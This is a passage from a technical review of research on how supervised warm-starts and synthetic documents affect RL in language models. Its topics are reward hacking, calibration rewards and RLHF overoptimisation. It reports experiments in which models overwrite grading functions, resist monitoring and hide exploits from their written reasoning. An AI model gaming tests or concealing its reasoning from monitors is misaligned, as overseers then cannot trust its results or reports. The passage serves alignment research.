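Jose and Stastny's documents led the model to approve of hacking when asked directly, in debates and under prompts designed to challenge its view. But after RL, it did worse than the model without documents on tests of broader misalignment, such as framing a colleague or resisting a monitoring system. Its four hacking runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Giving the model without documents the same permission to hack in its RL prompt did prevent broader misalignment. The model's stated views after SDF therefore poorly predicted how RL would change it.

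A second set of documents had the effect that Jose and Stastny intended. These documents said that reward hackers prefer to answer ethical questions as consequentialists, judging an act by its results. Neither the documents alone nor learning to hack without them made the model much more consequentialist, but when RL followed the documents, consequentialist answers became much more common. RL never rewarded answers to ethical questions, so the documents must have taught the model to associate hacking with consequentialism, and this association had little effect until RL strengthened the hacking.

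Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association more easily than break one formed in pretraining, such as the link between hacking and bad intentions. They tested this on one model and one RL environment, so the difference could also depend on the particular subjects.

### Documents about what Claude does

The documents in these experiments describe exploits or take an attitude toward them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about the model's own habits, neither of which demonstrates a hack. One set describes Anthropic's model Claude as always hacking when it can, and the other describes it as never hacking. Both sets use words related to hacking about equally often, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to what the documents claim.

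The main test used requests that invited a little cheating, such as a request for a persuasive review of a mediocre phone. Another model judged whether the tested model hacked, for example by exaggerating the phone's features, and whether its private reasoning was about maximising reward. The table gives results for the largest model in an internal series and for Claude Haiku, a smaller commercial model, before any post-training.

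| Measure | No documents | "Claude always hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Documents can thus make a model more or less inclined to hack. The effect is modest, and two of the smaller models in the series didn't follow the pattern. Some of the judging criteria were also vague enough that an innocent answer could count as a hack.

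A more serious exploit remained very rare. Hu and colleagues gave the models easy Python problems along with the grading code, which contained a function that the model's answer could overwrite. Before this test, the Haiku models had a short round of RL that rewarded only the answer format. The model trained on documents saying that Claude always hacks tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of answers, compared with 0.02% for the model trained without documents and 0.01% for the one trained on documents saying that Claude never hacks.

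### What later training removed

Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models more realistic post-training. Some received SFT on assistant conversations, while others went straight to RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both methods reduced test overwriting to zero or a rate indistinguishable from zero. They also removed the increase in deceptive behaviour except in one case, where deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1% to 1.5%.

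Subtler effects lasted longer, especially after RL. Models trained on documents saying that Claude never hacks still hacked less after RL, but not after SFT. Some models' tendency to agree with a user's political views also remained changed. Hu and colleagues think SFT removes more of these effects because its examples come from outside the model, whereas RL trains on the model's own answers. Developers normally use both in sequence, which would probably remove more than either alone.

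But RL can bring back an effect of the documents that SFT has hidden. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues used SFT to bring reasoning about reward down to a low rate in all the models, then ran RL with a grader that accepted hacks as well as honest answers. All the models hacked more afterwards, and those trained on documents that described Claude as always hacking reasoned about reward substantially more often than the rest. Similarly, the Olmo models in the AISI runs almost never hacked before RL but hacked a great deal after it.

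OpenAI researchers found in 2026 that documents meant to improve a model's behaviour often lost their effect after further training. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' result, because the later training determines which behaviours are reinforced. RL that rewards hacks can bring back a tendency to seek reward, while ordinary post-training does little to reinforce it.

Documents can also affect RL by making a model less capable. Hu and colleagues found that models trained on either set wrote fewer correct Python programs than models trained on neither. On problems a model can sometimes solve, this would leave fewer honest solutions for RL to reinforce instead of a hack. The effect should be small in the AISI runs, where honest solutions were already rare, but it could matter on easier problems.

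### The KL penalty and the model's written reasoning

Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty can make that reasoning less informative. They compared RL runs with a penalty weight β of 0 and 0.02. Olmo-32B learned to hack in both, but with the penalty it often claimed in its reasoning to be solving the problem, then wrote code that used an exploit. The 7B model behaved similarly, even though the prompt required its reasoning to match its output. In the 7B comparison, the model learned about the exploits from the prompt rather than from documents. The main SDF runs all used β = 0.

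The initial evidence came from a few pairs of runs, and Golechha and colleagues did not claim to have shown that the penalty was the cause. In a follow-up three months later, UK AISI ran Olmo-32B with three seeds, again describing the exploits in the prompt. Reasoning that hid the hack was consistently more common with the penalty. In Qwen-2.5-32B, tested with one seed, the rate of mismatch between reasoning and output was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

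The March explanation was that silent hacking might reflect memorisation, since the same three exploits worked on every problem. UK AISI now considers this unlikely to be the main cause, because Olmo-32B faced the same exploits without a penalty and described them openly. Its current hypothesis is that the penalty suppresses the description. The penalty effectively charges each token

β ln(π(token) / π_ref(token)),

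so the cost is high for a token that the trained model favours much more than the reference does. The tests score only the code. If the model can write the exploit without first reasoning about it, a sentence such as "I will exit before the tests run" earns nothing extra and may increase the penalty. Ordinary problem-solving text costs little, because the reference would have written it too.

When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the code, the rate of mismatched reasoning fell by about half. This supports the hypothesis but also means that suppressing the reasoning tokens cannot be the whole explanation. UK AISI describes the work as preliminary.

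The theory of the end point helps explain how such a small penalty could change the model's reasoning but not its hacking. A β of 0.02 is far too weak to outweigh the reward for hacking. On a problem the model cannot solve, it would keep hacks in the minority only if they began rarer than about one in 5 × 10²¹, even if passing earned just 1 point. But a silent hack and an openly described one earn the same reward, so even a weak penalty can determine which the model favors. At the exact optimum, their ratio would be the same as under the reference policy. Silent hacks should therefore dominate only if the starting model's rare hacks were already mostly silent, which researchers could check by sampling enough of them before RL.

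Silent hacking does not require a KL penalty. Meta's SDF runs used one (β = 0.01), and the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of hacks in the two Qwen models and nearly all of them in Llama and Gemma. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* has no matching runs without the penalty, but it does include penalty-free runs in which the prompt described the exploits. In those runs, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's reasoning hid 95% of its hacks when the prompt neither encouraged nor forbade hacking, and under 1% when the prompt included a request to hack. The wording of the prompt can therefore matter at least as much as the penalty.

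UK AISI also subtracted 0.5 points when Olmo's reasoning did not match its output, compared with the 4 points it gave for passing the tests. Olmo still hacked, but its reasoning matched its hacks almost every time. Models that hacked openly, whether because of this deduction or because they had no KL penalty, showed about three times as much misalignment in other tests as those that hacked silently. UK AISI suggests that reasoning openly about an exploit may lead a model to learn a broader lesson from it, though models that conceal their reasoning may be better at concealing misalignment in those other tests.

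## Experiments on confidence and variety after the warm-start

A warm-start affects how varied a model's answers are as well as what they contain. Stated confidence is easy to study because it comes from a short list of numbers, and researchers can count which ones a model samples. In one set of experiments, teaching a model to use more of these numbers before RL improved its calibration under all five RL methods tested. Studies of ordinary SFT are consistent with this result, since RL tends to improve a model less after a longer or more forceful warm-start. But one of these studies also reports reward hacking when the warm-start was too short.

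### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right and states a confidence of 70% every time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but doesn't help identify the three wrong answers. A second model also gets seven right, but states 90% for each right answer and 40% for each wrong one.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar stated confidence. It takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

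ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 50% means the confidences do not separate right answers from wrong ones.

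| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 points | 0.21 | 50% |
| 90% on right answers, 40% on wrong ones | 19 points | 0.055 | 100% |

Lower is better for the first two measures. Someone deciding which answers to check would prefer the second model, even though its ECE is worse. The second model also has a better Brier score, because that score depends on both calibration and discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

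### Rewarding accurate confidence

RL that scores only correctness gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately, and RLHF can even damage calibration that the model had before. Damani and colleagues introduced a method called RLCR, which subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = z − (c − z)².

If an answer is right with probability p and the model gives it confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also gets more reward by being right more often. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets zero reward.

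Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied how a model's habits before RL limit what such a reward can achieve. They sampled ten answers per question from three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo 3 7B) on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and most were high even for wrong answers.

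They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two other methods that reward calibration. ECE fell from 23.8–25.8 points to 7.8–14.2, but AUROC also fell, from 70.8–73.5% to 64.1–68.0%. The model had moved the few confidence values it used most closer to its average accuracy, without learning which answers deserved less confidence. After RLCR, its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

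The final benchmark results are more encouraging than the training curves. Average AUROC across eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 71.9% before RL to 82.4% after RLCR. It rose from 76.1% to 94.1% on the AIME 2026 competition, but only from 60.8% to 61.6% on MinervaMath. A calibration reward can therefore improve discrimination, though not reliably.

Lee and Lee (2026) tested RLCR separately in *RL-ARC*. They trained three models on a different set of mathematics problems, then evaluated them on mathematics and on unfamiliar tasks, such as general reasoning and factual questions.

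| Starting model | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 → 22 | 58% → 58% | 49 → 20 | 53% → 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 → 16 | 51% → 76% | 34 → 22 | 65% → 66% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 63 → 29 | 61% → 80% | 44 → 28 | 61% → 64% |

On unfamiliar tasks, ECE fell by at least a third for every model, while AUROC, a measure of discrimination, barely changed. On mathematics, discrimination improved greatly in two models and not at all in the third. The distilled Llama model had already learned from another model's reasoning, but the three models differ in too many other ways to attribute their different results to that warm-start. The Llama model solved fewer mathematics problems after RLCR (52%) than after RL that rewarded only correctness (59%).

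### Why a rarely stated confidence spreads slowly

Wang and colleagues explain the persistence of a few high values with a short derivation. Treat stating a confidence as a choice among the values c₁ to c_K. The model chooses cᵢ with probability

πᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ),

where the numbers ηᵢ are adjustable parameters. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected calibration reward for stating cᵢ is

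uᵢ = −p(1 − p) − (cᵢ − p)².

The average reward is J = Σ πⱼuⱼ. Raising ηᵢ increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢuᵢ − πᵢ Σ πⱼuⱼ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

The possible rewards differ by at most 1, so uᵢ − J is at most 1 in size and the gradient for cᵢ is at most πᵢ in size. A value that the model outputs 1% of the time therefore has a gradient of at most 0.01, however accurate it would be.

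The dominant value is also hard to displace. If the model outputs it with probability 1 − ε, the average reward J is within ε of that value's own reward, so the gradient for that value is at most ε. The gradients for all the other values sum to at most ε, so the total is at most 2ε.

A model that gets a question right 30% of the time might state 90% confidence in 99% of its answers and 30% in the other 1%. These two values have expected rewards of −0.57 and −0.21, and the average across all answers is about −0.566. The gradient for the accurate value, 30%, is 0.01 × 0.356, or about 0.0036. If the model used the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.09, which is 25 times larger.

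Taken alone, the bound predicts a delay, not a permanent failure. In this two-value example, exact training would always favour the accurate value, but the time needed would be roughly inversely proportional to that value's starting probability. The same relationship appeared earlier for a rare exploit that competes only with failures, and both calculations leave out learning shared between questions. But real runs stop after a limited number of steps, and entropy tends to fall as they go on. Sampling is a further obstacle, because with eight answers to a question, a confidence that the model states 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups.

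A model that never states accurate confidence values has a worse expected Brier score. If it always states at least 80% on the question it gets right 30% of the time, its expected score is at least 0.21 + 0.5² = 0.46, compared with 0.21 if it stated 30%.

### How CalibSFT broadens the starting policy

Wang and colleagues add an SFT stage called CalibSFT before RL. It has four steps:

1. The base model answers each of 36,915 training questions 50 times, which gives about 1.85 million answers.
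2. The researchers replace the confidence in each answer with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong.
3. They select equal numbers of answers for every target value.
4. They fine-tune the model on the selected answers. Right answers teach it the reasoning, the answer and the confidence, while wrong answers teach it only the confidence.

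If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 40%. The confidence target is then 70% for each right answer and 20% for each wrong one. These targets still average 40% over the 50 attempts, so the most accurate single confidence for the question is unchanged. But the model also learns to state less confidence in its wrong attempts than in its right ones.

The equal weights matter because targets based only on the success rate would be the same for right and wrong answers to a question, and targets based only on the result would all be 0% or 100%. In a smaller comparison after SFT, AUROC on mathematics was 79.7% with the even mixture, 73.3% with the success rate alone and 68.1% with the result alone.

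Balancing the targets mainly adds variety. Before balancing, 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, because the model solved many questions every time or never. The balanced set has 349 answers at each of 100 target values. After SFT, the model effectively used about 30 values with balancing and about 3 without, measured by the exponential of their entropy. With balancing, ECE was slightly better (14.2 points instead of 16.4) and AUROC was slightly worse (79.9% instead of 81.7%).

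### Five RL methods with and without CalibSFT

The main experiment compares five methods that reward calibration. RLCR, CoCA, DCPO and C3RL train accuracy and confidence together, while ReDoubt trains accuracy first and then confidence. All training used mathematics. The table shows averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight unfamiliar ones, which mostly test factual knowledge and reading. In cells with an arrow, the first figure is for RL without CalibSFT and the second is for RL with it.

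| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 71.9% | 46.9 | 65.7% |
| RL for correctness only | 31.5 | 73.2% | 51.5 | 64.2% |
| CalibSFT only | 14.2 | 79.9% | 25.5 | 61.2% |
| RLCR | 14.5 → 8.6 | 82.4% → 86.3% | 31.2 → 18.2 | 69.4% → 71.3% |
| ReDoubt | 16.9 → 14.3 | 81.1% → 87.0% | 24.0 → 18.9 | 69.9% → 73.9% |
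| CoCA | 20.0 → 18.5 | 80.7% → 85.6% | 24.1 → 18.9 | 66.8% → 71.2% |
| DCPO | 12.2 → 10.4 | 78.2% → 85.1% | 32.4 → 17.3 | 68.1% → 72.8% |
| C3RL | 28.1 → 14.4 | 68.4% → 79.7% | 48.0 → 17.4 | 62.2% → 63.0% |

CalibSFT improved both averages for every method on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy also rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on the other tasks. Repeating the RLCR and DCPO runs with three random seeds gave nearly the same results. With Gemma4-E2B in place of Qwen3-8B, CalibSFT cut RLCR's ECE from 23.4 to 12.5 points on six benchmarks.

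The variety lasted through RL. After RLCR alone, the model effectively used about 7 confidence values on both mathematics and the unfamiliar tasks. With CalibSFT first, it effectively used 49 on mathematics and 73 on the unfamiliar tasks.

The average improvements did not hold in every case. ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark. DROP, a reading test that Qwen3-8B mostly gets right, resembles the ten-question example. After DCPO alone, ECE on DROP was only 2.3 points, but AUROC was 59%, because the model's confidences clustered around its average accuracy. Running CalibSFT before DCPO raised ECE to 13.6 points and AUROC to 76%.

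These results show that the warm-start affects how well calibrated a model is after RL of a given length. They do not show that variety alone is responsible, because CalibSFT also teaches calibration directly, and by itself it matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics. A warm-start with equally varied but random confidences would separate the two effects. Variety may not be enough, because raising the entropy of the teacher's examples in *OPD Before RL* did not raise the reward after RL.

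On unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT alone made discrimination worse than in the original model, but RL then raised it above the original level for every method except C3RL.

### More SFT, less gain from RL

Ordinary SFT can narrow a model's reasoning in much the same way. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the same RL on the base Mistral-Small-24B and on checkpoints fine-tuned for 100 and 500 steps on about 15,000 short solutions to mathematics problems. The fine-tuned models began with much higher accuracy, but the base model overtook them during RL. The model with 500 steps of SFT ended lowest.

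Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label the kinds of reasoning in the answers. In the base model's run, behaviours such as checking a result and backtracking from a mistake were nearly absent at first but later appeared in about half the answers. They became less common in the runs that began with SFT. In the run with 500 steps of SFT, checking declined late in RL. The demonstrations were short solutions, so the model may have learned to skip such checks. The same number of SFT steps on longer reasoning might not have had this effect.

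The base model also kept enough variety for RL to improve results beyond the first attempt. On two competition benchmarks, RL raised pass@k (the share of problems solved within k attempts) by 13 to 30 percentage points for every k up to 128. The base model did not catch up with its RL-trained version as k grew, unlike the base models Yue and colleagues had studied.

Zeng and colleagues did not require a fixed answer format, which removed one common reason for a warm-start. When they penalised badly formatted answers, Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed because the penalty also applied to many correct answers. A more lenient check can therefore sometimes replace SFT that only teaches a format.

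Developers can also change how SFT learns instead of stopping it early. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow a limit from the RL algorithm PPO. For each token in a demonstration, they compute the ratio

r = π(token) / π_old(token),

where π_old is a recent copy of the model. Once r exceeds 1.28, the token stops contributing to the update. A token that starts at 10% probability can therefore push itself to about 12.8%, and must then wait until the researchers refresh the copy, which they do every few steps. Under standard SFT, entropy dropped sharply after each pass over the data. Under proximal SFT, it changed smoothly and stayed higher, and it remained higher throughout the RL that followed.

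| Model and warm-start | Mathematics, before and after RL | Other tests, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard SFT | 48.0% → 52.4% | 57.9% → 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, proximal SFT | 47.0% → 53.3% | 61.3% → 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard SFT | 36.8% → 40.5% | 50.5% → 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, proximal SFT | 35.9% → 41.8% | 59.3% → 62.0% |

On mathematics, the proximal models started about one point behind and finished about one point ahead. The gap on other tests is larger, but most of it existed before RL. About two-thirds of that gap comes from one instruction-following test, on which the standard Llama model scored 33% and the proximal one 70%. RL changed both scores by less than two points, so the warm-start largely determined the outcome on this skill, which RL did not train.

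Zhu and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation after each kind of SFT, using Qwen3-4B. On Arena-Hard, which compares chat answers, the win rate of the model with standard SFT rose from 17.9% to 26.5%, while that of the model with proximal SFT rose from 11.4% to 36.4%. Choosing between the two by their scores after SFT would therefore have meant picking the model that ended up worse.

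*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) limits SFT in another way, by making the model learn less from tokens it would have been unlikely to write. One version weights each token by its probability under a frozen copy of the model from before SFT, so a token with a probability of 50% counts ten times as much as one with 5%.

Earlier methods took the weights from the model in training. As a token became more likely, its weight grew, which made it more likely still, so learning concentrated on tokens the model already favoured. Switching to the frozen copy raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@16 by 14.8 percentage points. After RL, models that began with *PriFT* averaged up to 9.6 points higher in accuracy than those that began with other kinds of SFT.

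### Too little SFT and reward hacking

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* suggests that a warm-start can also be too short. Its main task is a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the unfamiliar version. The researchers started RL from many checkpoints of one SFT run. The table shows some of the results for Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO.

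| SFT checkpoint | Familiar rule, before RL | Unfamiliar rule, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% → 16.7% |
| 500 | 32.1% | 15.4% → 18.4% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% → 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% | 13.7% → 16.2% |
| 1,300 | 60.7% | 18.0% → 8.6% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% → 9.8% |

RL helped with the unfamiliar rule only when it started from the middle checkpoints, and even then it just matched the score that SFT had reached at checkpoint 100. The gain at checkpoint 800 was 13 of the 234 test problems, so single rows are not precise. But a LLaMA model trained with PPO showed a similar pattern. RL helped it when its accuracy on the familiar rule before RL was roughly 40–80%, a range in which the rewards reflect a good mix of successes and failures.

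This seems to conflict with *SimpleRL-Zoo*, where RL did best with no SFT. The base models' starting abilities may explain the difference. Mistral-Small-24B already averaged 27.6% on its benchmarks, so RL had plenty of correct answers to reinforce. In the card game, RL without SFT hardly converged, because the base model followed the instructions poorly and nearly all its answers scored badly.

The paper reports reward hacking after little or no SFT, but its only evidence is one run without SFT in which the reward rose while the success rate stayed low or flat. It does not give a hack rate or identify the exploit. If the reward included partial credit, for instance for a valid format, the model could have raised its score through that credit alone, which would be a much milder problem than overwriting a test.

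The result does fit the theory that a hack spreads most easily when the model gives few honest answers that RL could reinforce instead. In one SFT run on the card game, 80% of the model's attempts at checkpoint 10 had an invalid format, and it solved none of the unfamiliar problems. By checkpoint 100, no attempts had an invalid format, and it solved 17% of the unfamiliar problems. RL started from checkpoint 10 would have had far fewer honest successes to reinforce.

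Another run shows that RL without SFT can cause harm that its reward does not measure. After 400 steps of GRPO applied directly to Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's score on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 7.7% to 12.3%, but its score on a safety test fell from 74.5% to 6.5%. The paper does not present this as reward hacking, and the drop could partly reflect a change in how the model formatted its answers.

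Most of the studies of confidence and SFT length measure exploration or accuracy, so applying their results to exploits is partly inference. Adding variety is also unusually safe with a calibration reward, because for any given answer the model gets the most reward by reporting its honest confidence. Wider sampling can therefore only help RL find something better. When RL trains against a flawed test, however, the same variety could also help it find the exploit.

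A longer warm-start on honest examples could also reduce hacking, or it could increase hacking by narrowing the model to one method that fails on hard problems. The effect of *PriFT*'s weighting is also uncertain, because it would reduce what a model learns from a demonstrated hack only if the hack's tokens were improbable, and most hacks consist of ordinary code.

A direct test would be to save checkpoints from a single SFT run on examples without hacks, then run the same RL from each checkpoint on a task with a known loophole. Measuring honest success, entropy and the hack rate at each checkpoint before RL would show which measure best predicts how often the model hacks afterwards.

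## Records from RLHF pipelines

Developers' papers on RLHF go back to 2019. They describe training closer to that of working systems than most of the experiments so far, but few of them isolate the effect of the supervised stage, because it usually changed along with the model, the labels and the reward. One of the earliest papers comes closest to isolating it.

### Copying with and without a supervised stage

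In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Paid labelers picked the best of four summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. They started RL either from GPT-2 itself or from a copy first trained with SFT on human-written summaries.

| | Reddit, RL alone | Reddit, SFT then RL | News, RL alone | News, SFT then RL |
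|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first three words, before RL | 1.3% | 1.5% | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| Copies the first three words, after RL | 28.3% | 7.9% | 77.6% | 16.6% |
| Copies whole sentences, after RL | 71% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, after RL | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Without SFT, RL produced a model that mostly copied sentences, though it learned to skip openings such as "hi" or "hello". Ziegler and colleagues suggest that RL reinforced copying because GPT-2 occasionally copied and the copied summaries were accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying.

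It is debatable whether this was reward hacking. Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to those from the model with SFT on 80% of the Reddit posts and 74% of the news articles, and to the human-written summaries on 96% and 84%. The researchers took this as a sign that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy instead of judging the whole summary. But copying did keep the summaries true, while the models with SFT often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The warm-start prevented most of the copying but made the summaries considerably less accurate.

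The two starting models copied the first three words about equally often, so that rate did not predict how much they would copy after RL. The KL penalty may explain the difference, since it would have held the second model near a reference trained on human summaries. Those summaries rarely repeat long passages, and a count of opening words would miss this. The reward may also have differed. Each run probably ended up with its own reward model, because the researchers kept collecting labels on the current model's summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times during RL. Repeating runs with human labelers was expensive, and some of the gap could be chance.

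A bug in another of their tasks shows that a KL penalty guarantees little about content. The model was supposed to continue stories in a positive tone, and labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. A coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was rewarded for the worst-rated text but still pulled toward natural language. It learned to write fluent, sexually explicit continuations of any opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

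### Summaries that improved and then got worse

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started every RL run from a model fine-tuned with supervision on Reddit summaries and penalised divergence from that model. They expected the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RL model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

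The researchers then tested how far they could push RL by training models against one reward model with penalties of different strengths. Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimisation. As the models moved further from the SFT model, the summaries fell short of the reward model's predictions and then got worse. Eventually, people gave lower ratings to summaries that the reward model scored higher.

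Before RL, the reward model already favored longer summaries, an error that RL could exploit. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This bias probably explains some of the change in the summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger RL model's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

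Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the supervised model's probabilities could identify good summaries. When people compared two summaries from RL-trained models, they preferred the one to which the supervised model assigned higher probability at most half of the time. The reward model's scores matched people's preferences 62% of the time. Staying close to the starting policy limited the damage from a flawed reward, but a summary's probability under that policy was a poor guide to its quality among the trained models' outputs.

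This project produced better summaries than the 2019 one, but the improvement can't be attributed to the supervised start alone. The models were also larger, and the researchers collected labels in batches instead of continuously and trained and monitored the labelers much more closely. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same sequence of SFT, reward modelling and RL to general instructions in InstructGPT (2022), which became the standard example of the method.

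### Measuring overoptimisation

Collecting enough human ratings to track quality throughout many training runs is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The starting policies had been trained with SFT for two passes over InstructGPT's human demonstrations. The researchers then optimised these policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

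They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For RL, the gain in gold score fitted

R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy reward model. The curve peaks where its slope, a − b ln d − b, is zero, which gives

d* = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·d*.

The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times the value of d at the peak. In terms of KL divergence, this is about 7.4 times the value at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher.

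Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, followed a different curve, R(d) = d(a − bd). The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. RL needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under different methods.

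Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty weight. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so its effect resembled early stopping. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings, and PPO also slows drift by limiting each update. In later summarisation runs by Ackermann and colleagues, resetting the reference policy improved the gold score at a similar proxy score, so the path away from the starting policy can matter.

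One comparison comes close to varying the starting policy. A 6-billion-parameter policy began with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from RL, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The better starting policy therefore did not delay overoptimisation or make it worse. The researchers tried only two sizes and gave both the same kind of SFT, so the comparison does not test the effect of different demonstrations.

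The formula also predicts the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during RL. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

Four rounds would multiply the gain by about 2.4 at the distance where a single round would peak. The researchers did not test this extrapolation, and it would fail if later reward models had the same errors as the first.

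The same type of curve fits *direct* methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

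### How much preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more labels raised the gold score but could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)).

The model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within the budget K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt,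 the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The KL budget should grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some label information unused, and a larger one risks optimising the reward model's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. Increasing the number from 600 to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 40% if the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M).

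Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. ln M explained almost as much, 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(ln M) for that proxy when the labels were noisy. √(ln M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

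None of these tests used RL. The researchers drew 8,192 answers per prompt from a fixed model, then either picked the answer with the highest proxy score or reweighted all the answers by the exponential tilt. This isolates errors in the reward model but leaves out how updates on one prompt change the answers to another. The formula describes the height of the peak but not how quickly quality falls beyond it.

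The starting policy enters the formula through σ, the spread of true quality among its answers. If SFT halved that spread, the limit on the gain from RL would also halve for the same labels and KL budget, though SFT might raise average quality enough to compensate. Aouad and colleagues kept the starting policy fixed, so this consequence is untested. More varied wording would help only if quality also varied more. This may be why raising the entropy of the teacher's examples in *OPD Before RL* brought no benefit.

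### Confidence before and after RLHF

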